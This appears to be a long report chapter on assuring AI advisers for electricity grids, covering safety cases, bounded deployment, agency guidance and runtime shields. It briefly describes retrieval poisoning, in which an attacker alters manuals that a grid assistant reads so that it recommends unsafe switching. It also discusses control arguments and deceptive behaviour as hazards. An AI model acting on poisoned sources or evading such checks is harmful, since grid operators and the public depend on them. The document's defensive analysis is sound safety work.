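Another argument against waiting is that a laboratory cannot reproduce every situation a system will encounter, so some faults will appear only once people use it. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and Waymo notes that at this scale hard situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, happen regularly. A company can learn quickly from situations that recur so often, and most of the mistakes will be small.

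Using the switching adviser would reveal some of its faults. If it makes 20 recommendations a day and one in 500 is poor because a sensor reports late, the company can expect an example within about 25 days. An operator who notices can ignore the recommendation, and the developer can correct the fault. But a flaw that shows only in extreme heat with two lines out might stay hidden for ten years, and the company might discover it only when it causes the blackout. Learning from use works when mistakes are frequent, small and reversible, unlike the heatwave error.

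Learning from an adviser's use also requires finding out why a mistake happened. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such a utility might use an adviser for years and learn very little from it. Keeping proper records costs little compared with a blackout, so this is more a reason to fix the records first than to keep the adviser out indefinitely.

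### Slow regulators and liability after harm

Critics of prior approval often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An official who approves a harmful drug can expect public blame, while the patients who die waiting for a good drug are hard to identify, so officials have a reason to delay. In December 2020 Britain authorised its first Covid vaccine nine days before the United States did, and critics blamed excessive caution. But others have accused the FDA of haste, notably when it approved an Alzheimer's drug in 2021 on disputed evidence. The FDA's history shows that regulators err in both directions, but it isn't evidence of which error would do more harm on a power grid.

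Nuclear power may be the more telling example for an electricity company. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American rules for reactors, together with a legal cap on their owners' liability, almost entirely stifled nuclear energy, even though it has proved much safer than coal or gas. If that is right, the strict safety targets for reactors harmed some people by leaving them exposed to coal smoke.

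Weil, a law professor, would rather make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. Under the negligence rules that usually apply now, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which already covers blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, the developer pays even if it was careful. This gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, and lets them release useful products without asking permission. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic similarly asked California lawmakers for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Weil agreed with the aim but thought Anthropic's version too weak, because it would hold a developer liable only if its safety plan fell short of best practice, which in AI may not be good enough.

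The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. If the adviser's developer has $200 million in assets and insurance, a $5 billion blackout can cost it no more than a $200 million one. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If there were 25 such accidents for every $5 billion blackout, and courts awarded $200 million for each, the developer would face the full cost of the risk, assuming it could keep paying. But a near miss on a grid may leave no victim to bring a suit, as when an alert operator rejects a bad recommendation.

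Compulsory insurance might help, since an insurer would want to know how the adviser behaves in a heatwave before covering it. The insurer would then be doing the pre-deployment check in place of a regulator. Weil concedes that governments may need FDA-style approval as a backstop if small accidents turn out to be rare compared with catastrophes. An adviser that fails only in the worst summer would produce very few small accidents.

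## The view that deployment should rest on a safety case

To find that failure before the worst summer arrives, the grid company could write down exactly why it believes the adviser is safe. People who favour safety cases would allow the adviser into the control room only if such a document justified it, and only after engineers who had no part in writing the document had checked it for flaws. The people who want to deploy the adviser bear the burden of proof, as they do under the presumption of hazard. But they have to show only that it is acceptably safe, so they can weigh its benefits and compare it with operators working alone.

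### From Windscale to Grenfell Tower

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe this as part of a change in regulation. Inspectors had mainly checked that operators followed detailed rules. Under the new approach, the regulator set goals, and the operator had to work out how to meet them and argue that it had. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a plant know it best, and that detailed rules fall behind when technology changes quickly.

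The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Britain's railways adopted them after a fire at King's Cross station in 1987 and a crash at Clapham in 1988. Most recently, managers of high-rise housing adopted them after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. A utility that wrote a safety case for its AI now, before a disaster, would be unusually early.

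### Claims, reasons and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim, a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results or maintenance records, establishes the relevant facts, and the argument explains why those facts support the claim. Two other parts limit what the claim covers. The context describes the system and its setting, and the assumptions are statements taken to be true without proof.

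For the water company whose leak-detection model can close valves, the claim might be that the model will never cut off the hospital's water. The evidence is a list of the 12 valves the model can operate. The argument is that none of the 12 is on a pipe that feeds the hospital, so no mistake by the model can interrupt the hospital's supply. The context is this year's pipe network, and the assumption is that nobody reroutes the hospital's supply without telling the engineers who wrote the case.

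Safety cases often leave out the argument linking the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template that places evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. If a safety case doesn't explain why its evidence is sufficient, readers can't judge whether it is.

Engineers usually draw the case as a diagram, in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles hold the claims, called goals, parallelograms hold the strategies for breaking a claim into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence. Separate symbols mark context and assumptions. A small diamond under a goal marks it as not yet fully supported, which helps reviewers decide what to question. According to Feakins and colleagues, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a GSN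 safety case in 2014. The other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), uses only the three kinds of box in its name. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument box as a bridge from what the case's writers know or assume to what they want to show.

The word "acceptably" also has to be defined. British regulators commonly require a company to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The company may stop only when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The grid company would have to buy a $50,000 temperature sensor that would prevent $400,000 of expected harm, but it would not have to build a second control room for $300 million to prevent the same harm.

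### AMLAS, stage by stage

The most detailed method for building a safety case for machine learning is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It has six stages, which developers follow as they build the model, so they develop the safety case at the same time. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses this method to present a safety case for a machine-learning component in a car's emergency braking system, and reports that the process yields 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

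In the first stage, scoping, engineers decide how much of the whole system's safety depends on the model. If ordinary software will check each of the adviser's recommendations, safety depends less on the model. If the only check is a human operator, the engineers have to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

Next, they turn the model's share into measurable requirements. In one of the York examples, "identify pedestrians near the crossing" becomes a rule that the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be no more than 10 percent too large in any direction. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, which means coping with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. They must also reflect how much harm an error does. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30, though an accuracy score counts each as one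 mistake. Likewise, an adviser that cuts off ten megawatts too many makes a much less serious error than one that overloads a line.

The third stage concerns data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve because conditions can combine in so many ways. For a model that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems can't cover everything, but they want developers to identify the combinations missing from their data and explain why each gap is tolerable. The stage also requires three datasets, for building the model, for the developers' own tests and for verification. A separate team collects the verification data, looking for realistic ways to break the model, and hides it from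 the developers so that they can't tune the model to pass.

The fourth stage is training, during which developers log their choices and the reasons for them. The fifth is verification, in which people sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on the hidden data or prove mathematically that it has some property. Proofs are less useful than they sound; for example, a proof that an image model gives the same answer when no pixel changes by more than 0.06 provides little evidence of how well it will work in rain.

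In the last stage, deployment, engineers predict the model's mistakes and design the surrounding system to tolerate them. They test the two together in realistic scenarios, perhaps including a trial on live data while another, stable system does the work. They must also monitor the safety case's main assumptions for as long as the system runs. For instance, if a car's pedestrian detector works only in daylight, the car has to measure the light and hand control back to the driver at dusk.

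AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and it was written mainly for models that learn once from labelled examples. It also takes the safety requirements for the wider system as given. If the grid company never thought to require safe advice during a heatwave, its engineers could complete all six stages correctly and still deploy an adviser that causes a city-wide blackout.

### From the model to the people who depend on it

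The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument is meant to close that gap by connecting four arguments. The first is an ethical argument, which covers who gains from the system and who bears its risks. A system argument sits beneath it and covers the hazards of the whole installation, including its human operators. A model argument, which follows AMLAS, covers any model built for a specific purpose, and a fourth argument covers any general-purpose model, such as a large language model.

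The ethical argument matters for the grid because when the adviser sends power through the neighbouring district, the city gets the benefit and the neighbours share the risk of an overload. Habli and colleagues would have the company show that no group bears only the risk, which most switching studies would not consider.

Their system argument derives safety requirements from hazards. For a satellite that detects wildfires, one hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. The service must therefore locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and detect 95 percent of the fires that the satellite's instrument captures. Another hazard is sending crews to a fire that doesn't exist, so they also set a limit on false alarms, based on the existing service's average of 52 a month.

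In another of their examples, such a requirement changed a model. A system that learned to treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, recommended large sudden changes in the dose of one drug in 35 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for doctors treating the same patients. Such changes can dangerously raise or lower blood pressure. When the researchers added a penalty for them and retrained the model, the figure fell to 8 percent, still more than twice the doctors' rate. A safety case would have to justify the remaining difference or include a limit on dose changes that is enforced outside the model.

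*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step procedure for the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers define the system and the deployment decision, list the outcomes they must prevent, and justify their assumptions about the setting. They then divide the system into parts, assess the danger from each part alone, and assess the danger from parts acting together. They aim to show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below some limit, such as 0.1 percent, over a fixed period of use.

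Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the AI could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that outside measures would contain the AI even if nobody trusted it. A trustworthiness argument is that the AI could cause the catastrophe but will reliably behave as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned credibility.

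The company can make an inability argument for the switching adviser, since it has no connection to the breakers. Lee and colleagues list a claim of this type, that a system cannot send commands directly to industrial equipment. But the adviser can still cause a blackout by convincing an operator to act on bad advice, so the company also needs to argue that the advice is trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues identify two weak points in arguments of that kind: distribution shift and "black swans", which are inputs rare enough to escape testing but common enough to turn up in use. The heatwave with two lines out is an example of both.

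Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to build a library of reusable claims, arguments and evidence. Some of the claims hold only within stated limits. Others are comparative and require only that a system be as safe as whatever it replaces. They tested a comparative claim on an AI model that replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0 percent of the time and the human-AI pairs 2.8 percent. This supports the claim that the new arrangement is about as consistent as the old one, but it doesn't show that either picks the right bid, because two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. A utility should be careful about copying the method, because an adviser that learned from operators' past decisions will tend to agree with them even when they are wrong, for instance about whether a route that has always had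 spare capacity still does.

### A fragment of the adviser's case

A safety case for the switching adviser might begin with this claim: the adviser is acceptably safe for recommending line switching to operators in this control room, within its operating envelope. An operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which a company approves a system for use. Here it covers temperatures up to 38 degrees, the highest in the ten years of records, with up to two of the four city lines out of service. The context includes a map of the grid and the fact that only operators can move a breaker. (All the details are invented, like the grid itself.)

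The company identifies two main hazards. An operator might follow advice that overloads a line, so the company requires that no recommendation load any line or route above 95 percent of its safe limit at that afternoon's temperature. Operators might also come to depend on the adviser and struggle when it is off, so the company requires that they be able to take over within ten minutes. Four sub-claims support the top claim.

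| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the records cover the conditions in the envelope | 900 summer afternoons, with temperatures up to 38 degrees and up to two lines out | The grid has changed little in ten years |
| Model: its advice respects the 95 percent limit | No violations in tests on afternoons that the developers never saw | The company's figures for each line's limit are right |
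| Operating envelope: operators see advice only inside it | 50 trials in which the screen went blank as soon as conditions left the envelope | Thermometers stay accurate in extreme heat |
| Fallback: operators can manage without the adviser | Drills twice a year, with the adviser switched off and a clock running | Real shifts have as many staff as the drills |

The argument joining them is that if the model gives safe advice in the conditions its data cover, and operators see its advice only in those conditions, they will not see dangerous advice. In other conditions they work as they did before the company bought the adviser, and the drills show that they still can. On the afternoon of the heatwave, the screen goes blank because the temperature is above 38 degrees. The operators are still 140 megawatts short, but nobody sends the power through the neighbouring district on the adviser's recommendation.

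Now suppose a reviewer sorts the 900 afternoons. The temperature passed 35 degrees on 60, and two lines were out on 45. If the two were independent, about three afternoons (60 × 45 / 900) should have had both, but none did. The reviewer asks why and learns that the company never schedules maintenance in hot weather. The records therefore contain no example of a combination that the envelope allows. Engineers call a rebuttal like this a defeater, and this one defeats the sub-claim about data. It also weakens the sub-claim about the model, because the test afternoons came from the same records.

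The company could repair the case by narrowing the envelope so that above 35 degrees operators see advice only when at most one line is out. This takes little work, but operators would get no advice at 36 degrees with two lines out, when they could use it. Alternatively, the company could simulate a few thousand afternoons above 35 degrees with more than one line out and test the adviser on those. It would then have to justify the simulator, because Hawkins and colleagues require developers to show that the differences between a simulation and the real world don't matter. If the simulator's builders assumed that the neighbouring district always has 200 megawatts to spare, the adviser could pass every test and still be unsafe when the district has less.

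Once the company had written down which conditions its evidence was supposed to cover, the reviewer could find this gap without special knowledge of AI, by looking into maintenance schedules with a spreadsheet.

### The Nimrod and the paper exercise

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2013). BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), whom the government had asked to investigate, blamed the safety case for missing the danger.

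The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from Haddon-Cave's review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Feynman attacked the same reasoning after the Challenger disaster.

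Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that Haddon-Cave condemned the Nimrod safety case for its execution, and found that a careful version would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. But bad safety cases are not easy to recognise. This one had an independent adviser and a large budget, and nobody stopped it. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces the faults that Haddon-Cave found in many of the ministry's safety cases. They were too long and obscurely written, they buried the major hazards among minor ones, and they were often written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Haddon-Cave concluded that the system had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, as Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* recounts.

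A utility could check for most of these faults in an afternoon, by asking whether the writers have ever spent a shift in the control room and whether the heatwave appears on page 3 or page 300. It can't easily check whether the writers cared about the work, so a sound procedure has to work even if they didn't. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude.

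Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has the more basic objection that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that it is and overlook the rest, even if they are skilled and honest. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, also count Leveson among the critics who point to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. They largely concede that this evidence is lacking, and say that industries adopt safety cases because the idea looks sensible. Feakins and colleagues report a related worry from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who thinks that writing safety cases distorts thinking at AI companies and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence.

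The obvious remedy is to have someone argue that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review such an argument, called a "risk case", alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases altogether. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't answer Leveson's objection, and some form of organised opposition seems to be the best answer available. AMLAS includes a mild version, a separate team that tries to break the model. Outside reviewers can also do the job, as they have for a safety case from Google DeepMind, though the Nimrod shows that an independent adviser is not much use if it shares everyone else's assumptions. A grid company might do better to pay reviewers for each defeater they find, since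 even at $20,000 each, the one about maintenance schedules would have been well worth the money.

### Borrowing the name

The sharpest recent criticism comes from supporters of safety cases. Since 2024, researchers on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have adopted the term enthusiastically, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues observe that researchers justify this work by citing the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but argue that the record is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the engineering behind it, and that so far they mostly haven't.

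Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that frontier AI developers start their safety cases too late. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they scrap the system. AI developers tend to write one when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines. Engineers test how an engine copes with bird strikes, but this is one step among many, and they consider the engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design.

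Feakins and colleagues also find that the analysis of hazards is not thorough enough. Some of the AI literature counts only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model's subtly wrong goal, set by its developer, becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions, and who decides. Under such a threshold, the blackout in the invented city would count because it costs $5 billion, while the same fault in a small town might not appear in the safety case.

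AI developers have a partial excuse. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers train a large model on a simple objective and discover afterwards what it can do. Developers therefore can't list every hazard at the start. Habli and colleagues admit that designing for safety may be among the hardest things to achieve with frontier models. As an alternative to current practice, Feakins and colleagues offer an example that traces two hazards, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction, through development, deployment and later monitoring. But its evidence comes from the general research literature, so it shows what a proper case would look like, not that anyone could complete one for a real model.

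Even if the criticism is right about frontier models, it can still be reasonable to require a safety case for the switching adviser, because its job is much narrower. Its developer can list the hazards before choosing the training data, and might then notice that the records contain no cases of heat and outages occurring together.

This advantage shrinks if the developer builds the adviser on a general-purpose language model. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources on AI in engineered systems and concluded that greater use of general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure is likely to complicate the risks beyond what current assurance methods can handle. A utility can keep some of the advantage by having the model take its numbers from established engineering software, as Argonne's assistant for grid operators does. The safety case can then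 rely on the software for the arithmetic and has to justify only what the model chooses to calculate and how it presents the result.

### After an update

Suppose the developer delivers a new version of the adviser the following spring, trained on an eleventh year of records. The old safety case was written for the previous version. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the whole deployment stage for every update, including the integration tests. Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for the new top claim, that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support this claim, the company shows that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, and that safety measurements taken during use stay within preset limits. It also keeps a record of who approved the change.

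For a new version of the adviser, the company would have to recheck the sub-claim about data and gather all the evidence about the model again. The drills without the adviser would still count as evidence, unless the new version were so much better that operators began to rely on it more.

An overall average can mislead here too. Imagine that the company tests both versions on 10,000 simulated afternoons, 200 of them very hot.

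| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations on 9,800 ordinary afternoons | 18 | 4 |
| Bad recommendations on 200 very hot afternoons | 2 | 8 |
| Overall rate | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Rate on very hot afternoons | 1% | 4% |

A company that looked only at the overall error rate would install the new version because it makes 40 percent fewer mistakes, even though it is four times as dangerous in the heat.

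Small losses can also add up. If the company accepts any version whose error rate is at most 5 percent higher than its predecessor's, ten updates could each pass and together raise the error rate by 63 percent. Also comparing each new version with the first approved one would prevent this.

The company can run these checks only if it knows that the system has been updated. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on a language model that another firm runs and may change without notice. After such a change, the company's safety case would describe a system no longer in use, and its operators wouldn't know. A utility could insist in its contract on a fixed version, or on notice of changes and time to test them. If the supplier refuses, the utility can't honestly claim that its operators are using the system its engineers tested.

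The grid can also change while the model stays the same. If a data centre opens in the neighbouring district and draws 150 megawatts, a route that had 200 megawatts to spare on hot afternoons now has 50. The assumption that the grid has changed little is then false, and the safety case no longer holds. To catch this, somebody has to check the assumptions against the real grid every month. Few people seem to plan for that. Of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, at most a tenth connected the claims in a safety case to monitoring of the system in use.

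## Admitting AI in stages and with limited authority

If few companies keep checking whether a safety case still holds, it makes sense to limit the harm an AI system can do when the case no longer does. Infrastructure operators and government cybersecurity agencies tend to favour this approach. They would give the switching adviser very little authority in the control room at first and add more only as evidence accumulated. The company would have to show that something else stops a bad recommendation before it does much damage, which may be easier than showing in advance that the adviser gives safe advice in every heatwave.

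### Authority, connections and reach

*SoK* (2026), by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, calls this bounded deployment and defines it as the use of an AI system whose authority, connectivity and "consequence radius" are deliberately limited. Authority is what the system may do without permission. Connectivity is what it can reach and who can reach it. The consequence radius is how far the harm from a mistake can spread.

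Limiting one of these doesn't necessarily limit the others. The switching adviser has no authority over the breakers and needs no connection to them, but its consequence radius is still the whole city, because operators may follow its advice. To shrink that radius, the company would have to restrict what the adviser may recommend, perhaps by excluding every breaker whose switching could overload a main line into the city.

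Thapa and colleagues describe a similar danger involving an attacker. A grid operator uses an AI assistant that searches engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. The attacker alters one of those sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure. A hurried operator carries it out, so the attacker never has to break into the control system.

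Thapa and colleagues think bounded deployment should be the default for high-risk or irreversible actions. They also list the design of systems for bounded deployment as an open research problem, so a utility can't simply buy one.

### The agencies' safeguards

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published the most detailed official guidance on limiting AI in control systems. BP and several Australian infrastructure organisations contributed, so it also reflects the views of some operators. Under the guidance, a company should first ask whether an established tool already does the job.

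To keep intruders out, they recommend sending data out of the control network instead of letting the AI system in to fetch it. At the grid company, a computer on the control network might copy line loadings and temperatures to the adviser's server every minute through a one-way link. The adviser would show its recommendations on a separate screen, and operators would enter any switching commands by hand. An intruder who took over the adviser could still give operators bad advice but couldn't reach the breakers through it. Entering commands by hand takes a little longer and allows typing errors, but these drawbacks seem small compared with the added security.

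CISA and its partners also advise companies to limit how much AI can actively control without a person approving its actions first. They warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If AI only gives advice, companies can put its recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. CISA and its partners are stricter about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

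A company should also decide beforehand when it will go back to working without AI. CISA and its partners suggest thresholds for performance and safety but give no figures. Nobody can directly measure whether a recommendation is bad until someone has followed it, so the grid company needs a proxy, such as the gap between the adviser's predictions and the meter readings. On the neighbouring route in the heatwave, that gap is at least 120 megawatts, so a 50-megawatt limit would have blanked the adviser's screen before anyone followed the advice.

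A tight limit also causes false alarms. Suppose the adviser is unreliable on 2 afternoons in 1,000, and the limit trips on both of them and on 20 others. Only one alarm in 11 is genuine, and operators who had to judge each alarm might start to ignore them. Blanking the screen automatically avoids this problem because it leaves operators no alarms to judge. The company loses the adviser's help on 20 good afternoons, which is tolerable as long as the operators work well without it.

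Equipment makers now build AI into their devices, so a utility can acquire AI without deciding to adopt it. CISA and its partners give the example of models that predict changes in grid frequency. They advise buyers to negotiate contracts that describe the AI features, state when they can be turned off, and give the operator control over turning them off. Without that control, a utility can't enforce its own thresholds for those features. Buyers should also ask whether the product can run on their own premises without a constant connection to the vendor.

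All these safeguards rely on conventional automation or manual operation to take over when an AI system is switched off or fails. CISA and its partners want companies to add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety and incident procedures. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to work without it.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep a fallback. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, expects a correction in the AI market at some point and asks what a utility would do if a vendor's AI became unavailable overnight. Lee is chief executive of Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, and so has some interest in making utilities worry. Still, a company can fairly easily test whether it could cope by switching the AI adviser off on an ordinary day, although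 coping in a real emergency would be harder.

The guidance is voluntary, and much of it is general. Thapa and colleagues include it among frameworks whose principles are useful but give limited help with old equipment, continuous operation and vendor-controlled models. For example, a shift supervisor can't work out from a principle such as human oversight who may switch off the AI adviser during a night shift, or what to record before doing so.

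### Which decisions need a person

It isn't practical for a person to approve every action on a grid, where some decisions take milliseconds. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) match human involvement to the task. They accept fully automatic AI, within fixed safety limits, for balancing loads faster than a person could react. For predictive maintenance and steady operation, they suggest a human on the loop, who watches the system act and can override it. They say restoring service or reconfiguring a network needs a human in the loop, who must approve each action. In a crisis, they want a human in command, who sets the goals and limits for any AI.

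Line switching reconfigures the network, so it needs approval under this scheme. During the heatwave, somebody must also decide which homes lose power. Sharma and Pursiainen would leave that kind of trade-off to people in command, and they expect systems to move between these arrangements as conditions change.

The scheme is less helpful when a decision is both urgent and dangerous. A fault that could black out a city in two seconds leaves no time for approval, even though Sharma and Pursiainen want approval for decisions with such consequences. Grids already have protective devices for such cases, which disconnect overloaded lines without approval. Engineers accept this because the devices follow a simple, testable rule.

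### A check before every action

A runtime shield adds a simple rule of this kind to an AI system. It is a separate, simpler check that blocks or replaces the system's action when the action would break a safety limit. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, describes one for a grid. For each line, the shield divides the load by the line's safe limit to get a ratio, ρ. It simulates the grid one step ahead with the proposed action in place, and rejects the action if

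max ρ > 1,

which means that at least one line would exceed its limit.

Suppose the route through the neighbouring district can carry 400 megawatts. On the afternoon of the heatwave it already carries 320, which leaves 80 to spare. The adviser proposes to send 140 more. The shield calculates 460 / 400 = 1.15 and rejects the recommendation, so the operator never sees it. If the adviser instead proposes sending 80 megawatts and cutting 60, the route and both city lines are exactly at their limits, so every ratio is 1 and the shield passes the recommendation.

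Engineers would usually want some margin. Malik used a limit of 0.98 in experiments, and the limit in the adviser's hypothetical safety case was 95 percent. Keeping a margin has serious drawbacks when the grid is short of capacity, as the heatwave figures show.

| Highest loading allowed | Carried by the two city lines (MW) | Sent through the neighbouring district (MW) | Demand the company must cut (MW) |
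|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,160 | 80 | 60 |
| 98% | 1,137 | 72 | 91 |
| 95% | 1,102 | 60 | 138 |

With a 5 percent margin, the cut more than doubles. The recommendation is still useful, because without the neighbouring route operators would have to cut 198 megawatts at the same margin.

The company needs the adviser even though a conventional calculation can judge its answer, because checking a proposal is much easier than finding one. Thirty breakers, each either open or closed, can be arranged in about a billion ways, but the shield has to simulate only the arrangement that the adviser proposes.

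### From Simplex to shielding

Engineers were using this idea long before modern AI. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early version, the Simplex architecture, which was meant to help factories where people were afraid to change the software. In one example, a company's researchers had demonstrated a better production process in a pilot plant, but the main plant never adopted it. The technician who wrote the control program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production completely.

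The Simplex architecture combines two controllers with a monitor that chooses between them, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains. The complex controller performs well but has no safety guarantee, while the simple one is built to handle dangerous situations. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the arrangement on a computer that kept a pendulum balanced upright, and invited audience members to put bugs into the complex controller. They reported that changes to the software could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

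In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) proposed that the monitor reject any command that might make the system unstable and accept all others, so it does not have to know whether a command is the right one. The Boeing 777 has a similar design. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its backup uses control rules from the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions where the backup could still fly it.

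In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers state a safety rule in a formal language, such as that a water tank must never hold less than a litre. A program then uses the rule and a simplified model of the surroundings to work out which actions are safe in each situation. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or correct only its unsafe choices. Both designs interfere with the learner as little as possible.

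*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the same division of labour. It describes a Simplex-style layer that lets the AI act only while the assumptions behind its safety still hold, without aiming to verify the AI fully. For the switching adviser, this would require instruments that can detect when an assumption in the safety case fails.

### What the shield's guarantee depends on

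According to Malik, a shield enforces safety regardless of how good the AI is or what data it learned from. This is the main attraction of shields for a brittle system, since the shield still works even if the AI makes nonsensical recommendations in a heatwave. But the company then relies on the shield for safety instead of the AI.

First, the simulator must model the grid accurately. If it wrongly assumes that the neighbouring route always has 200 megawatts to spare, the error that could spoil the safety case's tests would also defeat the shield. The shield would calculate (200 + 140) / 400 = 0.85 and approve the advice that causes the blackout. Malik's shield made its forecasts with the same simulator that stood in for the grid, an advantage no control room has. Malik acknowledges that real use would need fast, reliable approximations.

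Errors are especially likely if the shield's own model is learned from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by requiring an action to be safe enough under the worst of a range of models that fit the data. If the company knew only that the neighbouring route had between 60 and 200 megawatts to spare, it could apply the same idea by assuming 60. The shield would then reject the dangerous recommendation, but it would also reject a harmless one to send 100 megawatts on an afternoon when 150 were available. Reading the route's meters would be better than assuming either figure.

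A shield also needs a safe action to substitute for the one it rejects. Malik's shield substitutes doing nothing, which is harmless on most afternoons. In the heatwave, doing nothing leaves 650 megawatts on city lines that can carry only 580, so ρ is already 1.12. The do-nothing fallback may partly explain why a shielded controller in Malik's tests still overloaded lines after forced outages. The safe alternative in the heatwave is to cut 140 megawatts of demand, and the company must work out beforehand which districts to cut and how to spare the hospitals.

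A backup that engineers can prove safe in advance may be hard to build. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) does not require that proof and instead relies on checks while the system runs.

Checking one step ahead may not be enough either. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. A check that covers only the next instant detects the danger when it is too late to stop. On the grid, suppose the neighbouring route has 150 megawatts to spare at two o'clock, so a recommendation to send 140 through it passes the check. By four o'clock, increased air conditioning in that district has left room for only 80 of those 140 megawatts, and the route is overloaded by 60. Malik leaves delayed overloads like this to future work.

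Longer forecasts would help, but the company could also check whether the system could still recover after a decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) treats a state as acceptable if a backup controller could very probably return the system from it to a safe region. By that standard, sending 140 megawatts at two o'clock is acceptable if operators can cut 60 megawatts as the route fills up, and doing so keeps homes connected for two more hours. Designers choose a total allowable chance of failure, and the method divides it into a small chance at each step. A company that accepted a 1 percent chance of failure over 1,000 switching decisions could allow 0.001 percent for each.

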